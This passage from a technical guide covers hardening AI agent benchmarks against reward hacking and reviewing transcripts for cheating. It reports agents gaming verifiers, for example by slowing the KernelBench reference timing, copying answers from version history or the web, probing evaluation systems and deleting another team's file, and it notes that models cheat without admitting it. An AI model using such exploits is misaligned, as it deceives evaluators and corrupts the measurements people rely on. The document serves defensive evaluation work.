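One of Zhong and colleagues' examples comes from KernelBench, which scores a program by its speed-up, the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. A hacker that had read the verifier's source code raised its score by slowing down the reference, and reported a speed-up of more than 93,000 times. The verifier relied on the submission not interfering with the reference, and running the two in separate processes removes that reliance. The exploit can be worked out from the formula alone, but no agent found it in 49 attempts without the source code.

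Both teams also ran the loop with a hacker that couldn't read the verifier. After Zeng and colleagues did this on Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 could still cheat in 91% of trials when it read the verifier, compared with 63% after the normal loop. In Zhong and colleagues' earlier study, published exploits worked slightly more often after such a loop than before it. They suggest that the repairs had added new machinery to the verifier without protecting it from those exploits.

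The two versions differ in whether they count exploits that depend on knowing the source code. Zhong and colleagues told the hacker to ignore exploits that nobody could plausibly find without the code, and hid the code in the last two of the ten rounds. Zeng and colleagues accept any exploit that works reliably, because they assume an attacker already knows the defences. The second approach is better for a benchmark whose code is public.

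### Sharing repairs between tasks

All the KernelBench tasks in the study use the same scoring program, so an exploit that works on one usually works on the rest. Zhong and colleagues gave the fixers a shared store of repairs, to which each fixer adds only changes that would help other tasks. When new repairs arrive, they are applied to the other tasks in place of the next attack. This cannot happen twice in a row for any task, because the search for exploits in that task would then stop.

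In the KernelBench run, 45 tasks contributed 171 sets of changes. The final verifier for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

Bad repairs spread the same way. One repair blocked a standard method of loading custom code that the task instructions demonstrated. In the eleventh round, a fixer noticed the problem and narrowed the repair, after which 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions passed. The task then imported the broad version from the store again, and the pass rate fell back to zero.

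On Terminal-Bench, where the tasks have less in common, sharing repairs lowered the success rate of attacks without hints from 24% to 17%, but it also lowered the pass rate of honest attempts from 73% to 65%. Sharing therefore makes most sense for code that tasks have in common, and a shared repair needs testing on each task that uses it.

For KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues used shared notes that each describe an exploit, the repair, the assumptions behind it and any honest solutions it blocks. The harness adds to each note whether the repair passed its checks, so fixers can also learn from rejected repairs.

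### What the first version achieved

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, and tested the results with stronger models that were not shown the verifier. In some attacks the model received a description of a published exploit, and in others it received no hints. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the target score.

| Benchmark and attacker | Before | After |
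|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, no hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

KernelBench was easier to protect because repairs made across a hundred tasks all improved a single scoring program. The 77 Terminal-Bench tasks had many different verifiers, and each still ran in the agent's container. Most of the published exploits tampered with tools in that container. The most successful one worked because the verifier did not check whether processes the agent had started were still running, and it still succeeded in 73% of attempts after the repairs.

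The zeros for KernelBench also depended on a correction made after the loop had finished. To save money, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference solution as the solver. That solution never needed the code-loading method that the repair had blocked, so the loop accepted a verifier that rejected every honest solution the stronger models wrote. Afterwards, a fixer looked at one of these rejected solutions and relaxed the two checks responsible. Honest solutions then passed as often as they had originally, and the attacks still failed.

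By contrast, relaxing the same checks in the fifth-round verifier let through 61% of the attacks Gemini 3.1 Pro made without hints, along with 98% of honest solutions. Before the change, the verifier had rejected all of these attacks and every honest solution.

On Terminal-Bench, where a model acted as the solver, the damage was smaller. The pass rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts fell from 76% to 65%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, a repair compared part of the calculation with the reference solution. This caught programs that only appeared to finish the calculation, but it also failed agents that had added regularisation, a common way to stop a model from fitting its data too closely.

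### Three checks on every repair

A single honest attempt after each repair clearly wasn't enough. In the October version, a repair must pass three checks:

- **Patch review.** A model compares the old and new versions with the instruction. It rejects repairs that remove or weaken a real check, hide the tests, tighten a tolerance beyond the benchmark's own definition, or otherwise change what counts as doing the task.
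- **Replay.** The new verifier scores a collection of saved honest solutions, and every one must pass.
- **A fresh attempt.** A solver that has seen neither the verifier nor the reference solution does the task from the original instruction. If it passes, its solution usually joins the collection for later replays.

When a repair fails any of these checks, the fixer receives the reason and can revise the repair. Replay alone would have accepted a bad repair in the image-classification task described earlier, where a shorter output specification left out a file that a new solution needed. All 11 saved solutions passed, and only the fresh attempt exposed the missing file.

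Zeng and colleagues measured the value of the three checks by removing them. Opus 5 solved 91% of its honest trials on the final version with all three checks and 71% with none. Removing only the replay lowered the figure to 88%, while removing only the patch review or only the fresh attempt didn't lower it. The checks seem to overlap, so removing one does limited harm.

### What separation and repair each add

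The October version also separates the agent from the verifier automatically before the loop starts, and the loop then repairs the remaining weaknesses. Its fixer can edit the output specification as well as the verifier and environment.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model than GPT-5.6 Sol, ran up to 15 rounds on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Zeng and colleagues then had Sol attempt each task three times under each of four conditions. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

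| Sol's trials | Original | Separated | Separated and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solving | 90.5 | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Attack without hints | 43.5 | 19.9 | 7.8 |
| Attack with known exploits | 88.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Attack with the verifier's source | 82.4 | 89.9 | 49.3 |

Separation almost eliminated the known exploits, most of which relied on tampering with the verifier's surroundings. Repairs alone did not stop them. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without separation, known exploits still worked in 82% of Opus 5's trials.

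However, a designer who had tested the separated version only with known exploits would have seen an attack success rate of 3.9% and might have released it, even though an attacker that read the verifier succeeded in almost nine out of ten trials. Sol did worse with a list of known exploits than without one, probably because the list directed it to methods that no longer worked.

The repairs nearly halved Sol's success when it could read the source. Opus 5's success fell from 96% to 63%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 78% to 40%. A weak model can therefore make a benchmark more resistant to stronger ones, but the repaired benchmark was still far from secure. Across three attempts with the source, Sol hacked 63 of the 102 tasks at least once.

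These percentages allow a fair comparison between versions of the same tasks, but they don't estimate how vulnerable Terminal-Bench is as a whole, because Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that Luna could both solve and hack.

KernelBench gave similar results in October. Separation, which for KernelBench included measuring running time outside the submitted program, cut Sol's success rate without hints from 86% to zero. With access to the verifier's source, Sol still succeeded in 63% of trials after all the repairs, and Opus 5 in 81%. The zeros in the June paper came from attackers that couldn't read the verifier, so they don't show that KernelBench was secure against an attacker that could.

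### One repair or many

A cheaper approach is to collect many exploits first and repair them all at once. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the separated tasks, using up to 45 attacks to gather as many as 15 successful ones before a single repair. These are Opus 5's results, again as the percentage of trials that succeeded:

| Version | Honest solving | Attack without hints | Attack with the source |
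|---|---|---|---|
| Separated only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| One repair, with the three checks | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
| One repair, without the checks | 83.0 | 18.6 | 72.5 |
| Two rounds of the loop | 92.8 | 18.3 | 76.8 |
| Fifteen rounds of the loop | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

Two rounds of the loop protected against attacks better than one checked repair based on many more exploits, probably because some weaknesses only become visible after a repair. In one programming task, both methods added new tests that relied on a comparison function the submitted code could alter. The single repair left that function in place, but in the loop the hacker attacked the new tests and found it, so the fixer had to replace it.

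The loop cost about $1.45 per task and the single repair 24 cents, so some of the loop's advantage may come from the extra computation. The $1.45 leaves out some of the model calls, but it is small next to the cost of writing a task. More rounds would probably have helped, because Opus 5's success with the source was still falling between the tenth and fifteenth rounds.

### How many tasks agents can hack

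The two papers appear to disagree about how common hackable tasks are. Both report an audit in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass command-line tasks from five collections without doing the work or seeing the verifier. Zhong and colleagues count 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968 (16%), including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Zeng and colleagues count 409 out of 1,860 (22%), including 47 of the same 89.

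Both counts rest on the same 3,632 transcripts of successful hacks, which the researchers had published as a dataset in April, so the increase doesn't mean that agents got better at cheating or that the benchmark got worse. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), which introduced the dataset, gives a third count, 331 tasks. Both later papers find 238 hackable tasks in SETA, so the entire difference between them is in the Terminal-Bench family, where the count rises from 85 to 171. Neither paper explains the change. Some of the collections overlap, so the researchers probably matched transcripts to tasks differently.

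The share of Terminal-Bench 2.0's tasks that agents can hack seems to lie between 15% and 53%, and is probably closer to the higher figure. In a separate experiment, Zhong and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro attack 77 tasks from the first two versions of Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each and no hints. After a judge excluded honest solutions, it had hacked 36 of the tasks (47%). The June audit had listed only 28 of the 77 as hackable, although it used three models.

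Because the researchers had told the agents to cheat, these figures measure how many tasks allow cheating, not how often agents cheat in normal trials.

### Who decides what counts as a hack

A hacker sometimes solves the task properly despite its instructions, so someone has to separate hacks from legitimate passes. In the audit, 4,848 transcripts passed the verifier, and a model judged 75% of them to be hacks. The researchers checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no mistakes. This check could reveal legitimate passes mislabeled as hacks, but not how many of the other 1,216 transcripts were hacks that the judge had missed.

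The judge also affects the published results. The Terminal-Bench figures of 39% and 17% count everything the verifier accepted. They fell to 32% and 13% when Zhong and colleagues removed the passes that a judge considered honest. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the three attackers, so it assessed its own transcripts. Checking a sample by hand, or with a judge from another developer, would have shown whether this affected the results.

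Some cases are hard for people to judge too. One task asked agents to find suspicious connections by capturing network traffic, but an agent read the addresses in the application's source code instead and reported them correctly. Zhong and colleagues count this as an exploit, which is reasonable because the instruction had named the method. Designers should remove the source code from the environment if the method matters, or drop the requirement to capture traffic if only the addresses matter.

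Judges also rely on the agent's written reasoning. According to *Terminal Wrench*, removing the agents' reasoning from the transcripts reduced a judge's accuracy from 0.97 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants weaknesses in the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and records whether agents exploit them by finding a hidden solution or reading the tests. This removes the need for a judge to decide whether an agent cheated. The method detects only the planted hacks, so it is better for comparing how readily models cheat than for finding a benchmark's own weaknesses.

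### When the hacker finds nothing

Zeng and colleagues' loop labels a task "robust" when three attacks in a row fail, provided that the loop has accepted at least one repair and no earlier attack on the same version earned the score. They stress that the label is not a guarantee. One KernelBench task received it after five repairs, and Opus 5 then found another exploit. The verifier timed only the graphics chip, on the assumption that the work was happening there, so work done on the main processor didn't count. Measuring the total running time as well should make that assumption unnecessary.

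Three failed attempts are weak evidence even about the hacker in the loop. If attempts are independent, an attacker that succeeds 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 10%, a tester needs 29 failures in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. That result applies only to the attacker tested, and repeated attempts by one model tend to miss the same exploits.

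Changing the verifier is not enough to fix some tasks. Zhong and colleagues mention one that asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times before deleting it. The verifier can check only that the file is gone, which would also be true after an ordinary deletion. The designer has to change the environment so that it records the overwriting, or drop the task.

### A release procedure

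1. **Collect honest solutions.** Get them from several models and, if possible, from people. Give some to the fixer as examples and keep the rest for the final test.

2. **Separate the agent from the verifier.** Do this before any repairs, since it stops most known exploits at once.

3. **Attack every task.** Use attackers that see only the task, attackers with a list of known exploits, and attackers that can read the verifier. Bercovich automated a "please hack" run for every task proposed for Terminal-Bench. Bercovich also suggests giving agents an outline of the tests and seeing whether they do better than expected.

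4. **Find the cause of each exploit.** A transcript shows one way to cheat, but the designer needs to know what made it possible. As Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, points out, the fault may lie in one task or in the harness, where it affects every task. Write down what the verifier trusted, and make the repair where that trust begins.

5. **Check each repair, and have a person approve it.** Apply all three checks from the October version. When Buchanan and colleagues used agents to repair Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agents could only propose changes, with at most five attempts per run, and maintainers decided which to accept. Some of the proposals they reviewed only treated the symptom, for instance by loosening a text match.

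6. **Stop according to a rule set in advance.** A reasonable rule is to stop work on a task after 29 consecutive failures by attackers that can read the verifier, and to restart the count after every repair. In Zeng and colleagues' study, dozens of attacks by Luna and a repair cost 24 cents per task, so this is affordable with a cheap model. Set a maximum number of rounds too, such as 15. If a task still has a working exploit by then, redesign it or leave it out.

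7. **Test the finished version with new attackers.** Freeze the benchmark and use the strongest models available, including some from developers whose models took no part in the loop. Run honest trials as well, and score the solutions kept back in the first step. Decide beforehand what results would prevent release, such as any success with a known exploit or a fall of more than two points in honest solving. If a task fails, repair it and test it again with an attacker that hasn't seen it.

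## Reviewing the runs and scoring those that cheated

Testing a benchmark before release can't find every exploit, and a new model may discover one that earlier attackers missed, so evaluators have to review the runs behind a score before they publish it. A good review has five steps: write down beforehand what agents may do, screen every transcript with both a program and a model, have people check each finding against the agent's commands, apply a fixed scoring rule to runs that cheated, and publish the score with and without that adjustment.

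### A warning in the scores

Scores can suggest cheating before anyone reads a transcript. Poolside, which trains coding models, left one training over a weekend with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. By Monday its score on SWE-bench Pro had jumped by 20% to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. Adams, Patankar and Martin write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that they suspected reward hacking because the model had made no such jump on other benchmarks.

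The transcripts showed the model copying repairs from the projects' version history. After Poolside removed the later versions, reviewers found agents looking for the same repairs on GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives and package registries.

Other evaluators can easily make the same comparison. A real gain in programming ability should raise scores on several coding benchmarks, so a large gain on only one is a good reason to read the transcripts. But an exploit that adds only a few points, or that a model has used since its first test, won't cause a visible jump, so evaluators also need to review runs whose scores look normal.

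### Writing down what agents may do

When CAISI searched its logs for cheating, it found that some of its own instructions were at fault. On the web-security benchmark CVE-Bench, it had banned looking up any details of the flaw that agents had to exploit, even though it considered downloading the application's source code reasonable, since human researchers do the same. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, it had never told agents not to look up the answers.

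The new CVE-Bench rules allow agents to study the source code but not published analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. An agent also fails if it brings down the server by some other method. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating every rule evaluators intend to enforce, and no others. The clearer rules also reduced false accusations by CAISI's automated reviewers.

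Borderline cases are easier to decide before anyone knows which model will benefit. In a Terminal-Bench task about path tracing, a way of rendering images, an agent found a similar program on its author's website and took ideas from it. Adams and colleagues were unwilling to call this cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill. A rule that permits related programs but forbids solutions to the task itself would have settled the question in advance.

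### Screening every transcript

Reviewers should screen failed trials as well as successful ones. AISI once misconfigured a security task, making it unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat, and it set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A review of only the successful trials would have missed this.

Programs and models make different mistakes when they screen transcripts for cheating. A program can search thousands of messages for known signs, such as a web search that names the competition a puzzle came from, but it can't judge the context. A model can judge context but may overlook a single command in a long transcript. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model judge used by the security company Dreadnode, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages.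 The researchers added a program that flagged every suspicious pattern, had the judge reconsider the cases where the two results differed, and left those still unresolved to a person.

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI describes using three model reviewers and averaging their confidence. Each reviewer gets the transcript, the score, the intended solution, and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. It returns a confidence from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can find them quickly. CAISI advises starting with reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search, and then narrowing the criteria. Disagreements between reviewers often reveal an unclear rule.

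When cheating is rare, a larger share of flags are false alarms. Suppose a screen catches 90% of cheating trials and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If agents cheat in a third of 1,000 trials, the screen flags about 300 cheating trials and 33 honest ones. If they cheat in 1.3%, it flags about 12 cheating trials and 49 honest ones, so about four in five flags are wrong.

### Checking each finding against the commands

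A person therefore has to check every finding before it affects a score. In a security task, for example, an agent that reads a secret file on the target server has done what it was assigned to do, but an agent that runs the same command on its own machine may be stealing the answer. CAISI's reviewers also flagged legitimate solutions as suspicious until CAISI showed them the intended solutions.

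In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues counted an attempt to cheat only if the agent's commands showed that intent, for example by editing the program that collects the work. They did not count 11 borderline cases, such as a brief edit to a local build script, but listed them separately. They could use an agent's written reasoning to support a finding but never required it, because some models show much more of their reasoning than others.

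AISI's results support that choice. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Asking models afterwards was no more reliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A reviewer who required a written admission would mostly catch the models that reason most openly.

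The commands an agent ran are better evidence, as long as the harness stores the log where the agent can't change it. None of the agents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that includes cases from capability evaluations, took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs.

Even a careful review will miss some cheating. AISI tested its monitor on examples of cheating that people had found, but it still treats its counts as lower bounds. Adams and colleagues point out that a judge built around known exploits will catch only those. Evaluators can estimate how much cheating they have missed by having people read a random sample of the unflagged passes. If 60 such transcripts contain no cheating, the rate among unflagged passes is probably below 5%, because at a 5% rate the chance of finding none in 60 would be just under 5% (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). For the capability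 results it publishes, AISI also reviews the transcripts manually.

Reviewers should keep transcripts that contain cheating away from agents that have yet to take the test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, and 34% did so even after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected.

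### How much cheating inflated one benchmark

Dreadnode's study, published in July, shows how much a review can change a result. Kouremetis and colleagues tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles. To solve each puzzle, an agent has to find a *flag*, a secret string hidden in a program or server. Agents could search the web, where people had published solutions to many of these puzzles. Each model attempted every puzzle under three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 transcripts.

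When the instructions didn't mention cheating, agents passed 41.5% of the trials. But 78 of the 210 passes, or 37.1%, involved cheating, so the solve rate was only 26.1%. Every model cheated except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which also passed nothing. Some models lost far more than others:

| Model | Puzzles passed, of 23 | Passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 |
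| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 |

The first four models look equally good by pass rate, but their solve rates range from 35% to 65%.

The solve rate probably understates what the agents could do, though. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the transcript contained any sign of cheating, even if the agent's search had turned up nothing useful. Many agents could also solve the puzzles honestly. Under the strictest instructions, cheated passes fell from 78 to 11, while honest passes rose from 132 to 174, or 34.4% of trials. That may be a better estimate of ability than either the 41.5% that includes cheated passes or the 26.1% that excludes them.

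### Why earlier audits found so little

Two earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in 0.3% and 3.4% of transcripts. These figures are much lower partly because the audits counted different things.

The 0.3% comes from CAISI's search of its logs in 2025. CAISI confirmed four successful cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which the agent had found the answer online. It divided these by all logs, including those of failed runs, and noted that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Calculated the same way, Dreadnode's figure would be 78 cheated passes in 506 trials, or about 15%.

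That still leaves a fiftyfold difference. CAISI tested older models, most of which never found an answer online, and they had to search from the command line or with their own Python code. Dreadnode gave its agents dedicated search tools. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions in earlier evaluations may also have discouraged cheating, but CAISI's Cybench instructions had no rule against looking up solutions, so this can't explain its figure.

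The 3.4% comes from a study called Meerkat, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful transcripts. Like Dreadnode's 37.1%, it is a share of passes, but according to Kouremetis and colleagues, Meerkat counted agents that had actually found a published solution or overwritten tests. Dreadnode also counted searches for a published solution and attempts to read the answer from the evaluation software.

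### What instructions against cheating can do

In its second set of instructions, Dreadnode told agents to solve each puzzle legitimately and not to search for the answer. In the third, it listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Agents tried to cheat in 33.0% of trials with no such instruction, 18.6% with the second set and 8.5% with the third.

The instructions worked much better against web searches than against other methods of cheating. Between the first and third sets, the number of trials in which agents cheated by searching the web fell from 161 to 25, while the number in which they probed the evaluation software rose from 15 to 20. Seven models probed the software only after the strictest warning. Eight models still cheated in at least one trial they passed.

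An abridged account by Kouremetis (2026), also titled *Every Model Cheats*, reported that the instructions had increased cheating in four models. The full paper is more cautious, because each model attempted each puzzle only once per set of instructions, and 18.9% of results changed between sets even without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that a difference of four puzzles or fewer may be due to chance. Cheated passes rose only from one to two for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from none to two for Qwen3 Coder Next. Gemini 3 Flash's attempts to cheat rose from 7 to 16 under the second set, but its sessions were unusually long, and the increase was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

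AISI also found that stating the rules in its tasks doesn't stop cheating. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In Dreadnode's study, GPT-5.4's rate was 56.5% with no instruction, 30.4% with the second set of instructions and 8.7% with the third.

Every benchmark should instruct agents not to cheat, because the instruction takes almost no effort to add and makes it fairer to penalise an agent that ignores it. The evaluator still needs to block access to the answers and review the transcripts.

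### Why OWE-Bench had fewer attempts

Cole and colleagues had models read all 2,912 OWE-Bench transcripts and checked by hand every finding they counted. They found attempts to cheat in 38 trials, or 1.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to recover hidden answers by guessing the random seeds used to generate them. In seven trials, Gemini 4 Argon wrote special-case code for the public MicroPython examples, and that code failed the hidden checks.

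Eight attempts that broke the rules earned points. Six returned stored example parts, although the task asked for a program that could build unfamiliar parts from drawings. The other two kept working data outside the permitted folder. Setting all eight scores to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and did not change the rankings.

Both studies counted failed attempts, so the 1.3% corresponds to Dreadnode's 33.0%, not to its 37.1% of passes. But the settings were very different:

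| | Dreadnode's study | OWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Published answers | Available for many puzzles | None in the web snapshot, which predates the tasks |
| Network | Live web search | Saved pages only |
| What earns the score | One secret string | A program, model or design that works on hidden cases |
| Searching for a solution | Counts as cheating | Recorded separately |

An OWE-Bench agent had little to gain by cheating, because there was no short answer to copy and tampering with the grader never raised a score. Some of the difference also comes from how cheating was defined, since Cole and colleagues would not have counted most of the behaviour Dreadnode observed. The 1.3% is good evidence that cheating did not distort OWE-Bench's ranking, but it doesn't show that the same models would behave well if they had live web access and the answers were published.

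### Planting a shortcut

Evaluators can also measure cheating without a judge by planting shortcuts in tasks. Roth and colleagues call such a task a *hack-verifiable environment*. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, released in August, the shortcut is a folder with the task's reference solution and tests, along with a note identifying them. Software records every time the agent opens or changes one of these files.

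Five models attempted each of the 89 tasks once with no instruction about cheating, and once with each of four increasingly specific instructions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent used the planted files.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 47.7 |
| Avoid unintended solutions | 15.9 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
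| Don't exploit leaked information | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 52.3 |
| Don't open solutions or tests | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Don't read this folder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 16.3 |

The second row is the most realistic, because a designer who knew exactly what to forbid could usually remove it instead. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. It didn't help with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%, though chance could explain the rise.

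The log proves that an agent opened a file, but not why. In one run with no instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user, and offered to redo the work without them. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the solution file after a warning about leaked information. Both runs count as hacks. An agent could also set off the monitor by innocently searching every file in its working folder for a word.

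*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants its shortcuts in data instead of files. In its machine-learning tasks, the public data contains a shortcut that is missing from the held-out data, so an agent that relies on it scores much better on the public data. This gap in scores also needs interpretation, because an honest agent might use a misleading pattern without realising it.

The monitor checks only the planted files, so the rates in the table are lower bounds on how often the models cheated. A model's record with one kind of shortcut is also a poor guide to its behaviour with another, so planted shortcuts show little about unplanned ones. In Roth and colleagues' games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a planted programming error in 28% of its runs. GLM-5.2 cheated more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, but less often than all three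 on ImpossibleBench, which gives agents tests that contradict the instructions.

A designer who plants shortcuts should put them in a separate copy of the benchmark. Scores from that copy don't measure ability, since agents can access the answers.

### A tendency to cheat is not a flaw in the benchmark

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often different models cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

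GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7 (*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

These rates measure a model's tendency to cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios, not how well any other benchmark resists cheating. A benchmark with its answers in an open folder is badly designed even if GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't use them, and one that prevents cheating can score Gemini 3.8 Flash fairly. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs but made at most three attempts in its 208 OWE-Bench trials, according to Cole and colleagues' counts. Evaluators can use the tracker to decide which models' transcripts to read most closely, but a low rate doesn't justify skipping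 the review.

### Scoring the runs that cheated

Once a person has confirmed that an agent cheated, the evaluator has to decide what the trial is worth. The choice can matter more than the cheating itself. Without an instruction against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed eight of Dreadnode's 23 puzzles honestly and 11 by cheating. It also cheated on the four it failed. The same 23 trials can therefore give very different scores:

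| Treatment of cheating | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 19/23 | 83% |
| Score cheated trials as zero | 8/23 | 35% |
| Exclude cheated passes | 8/12 | 67% |
| Exclude every trial with an attempt | 8/8 | 100% |

Rerunning the puzzles with instructions against cheating produced different scores again. Opus 4.8 solved 20 honestly under the milder of the two sets of instructions and 14 under the stricter one, for scores of 87% and 61%. It could evidently solve many of the puzzles on which it had cheated.

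Each rule also creates an incentive, mainly for the developers who train and submit the agents. Suppose an exploit always works, and the review catches it 90% of the time.

If runs caught cheating score zero, an agent that cheats averages 10%, so cheating raises its score only on tasks it would solve honestly less than 10% of the time. These are the hardest tasks, which is another reason to review them most carefully. A score below zero would deter cheating more, but it would also penalize falsely accused agents more.

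PostTrainBench asks agents to improve a language model through further training. It gives a run flagged for cheating the original model's score, so the agent gets no credit for the exploit. But an honest attempt can make the model worse, in which case the agent scores lower than one caught cheating.

Leaving cheated trials out of the score rewards an agent for cheating on tasks it can't do, because those tasks no longer count against it. Kouremetis and colleagues report that Anthropic excluded cheated trials from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores. CAISI suggests discarding such trials when they are rare and marking them as failures when they are common. The choice hardly affects the score when they are rare, so it is simpler to always mark them as failures.

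Giving an agent a rerun after it is caught cheating means that cheating first raises its expected score, even if most cheating is caught. If reviewers catch 90% of cheating, an agent with a 30% chance of solving a task honestly would average 10% from undetected cheating plus 27% (90% × 30%) from honest reruns, for a total of 37%.

A score of zero is the best default when the rule was clear and the exploit reached the submitted work. Cole and colleagues scored runs this way. An attempt that the agent abandoned, or that had no effect on the submission, should count towards the published rate of attempts but not change the score. If the benchmark was at fault, for example because a rule was ambiguous or the environment contained the answer, the evaluator should fix the task and rerun it for every model. Rerunning only the models that were caught would leave the others with scores from an easier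 version.

The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing any results and publish both the raw and the adjusted scores. Cole and colleagues released the original scores of the trials they had set to zero, along with the borderline cases, so readers who disagree with a decision can recalculate the ranking.

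## Publishing scores and maintaining the benchmark

According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 passed 83.8% of trials on version 2.1 of the benchmark and 33.8% on version 3.0, a harder set of tasks released in July 2026. Either figure is misleading if published without the version number.

Developers often leave out details of their benchmark setup or change the setup between models. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model. Only a third of a card's agent benchmark results were comparable with those of the same developer's previous leading model. The rest differed in the benchmark, its version, the subset of tasks or the harness.

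### What to publish with a score

The table lists what readers need. One example comes from *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research organisation Epoch AI reports its own runs of that benchmark.

| Publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version and subset | Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own systems |
| Harness | Moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 cut its accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, as Buchanan and colleagues report |
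| Limits | A larger budget per task closed that gap, so the slower harness had mostly run out of time |
| Number of trials | An average over eight trials and the best of eight are very different scores |
| Uncertainty | A lead of a few points may be due to chance |
| Cost | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both passed about 34% of trials on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but Sol cost about 40% less |
| Network access | Terminal-Bench 3.0 lets agents use the live internet, while OWE-Bench offers only saved pages |
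| Cheating rule | Scoring cheated trials as zero or leaving them out can change a result by dozens of points |
| Known flaws | Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" at the top of its page |

Evaluators who build their own set-up should also show that it works. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit unrelated to CAISI, did this by reproducing OpenAI's reported result for GPT-5.4. CAIS also documented its hardware.

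### Why more trials don't make up for few tasks

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 54.6% on OWE-Bench has an approximate 95% confidence interval from 46.2% to 63.0%. Cole and colleagues calculated the interval from the model's average score on each task, as

m ± 1.96 × s / √n

where m is the overall score, s is the standard deviation of the task averages and n is the number of tasks. The margin of 8.4 points implies that s is about 22 points, because Fable did much better on some tasks than on others.

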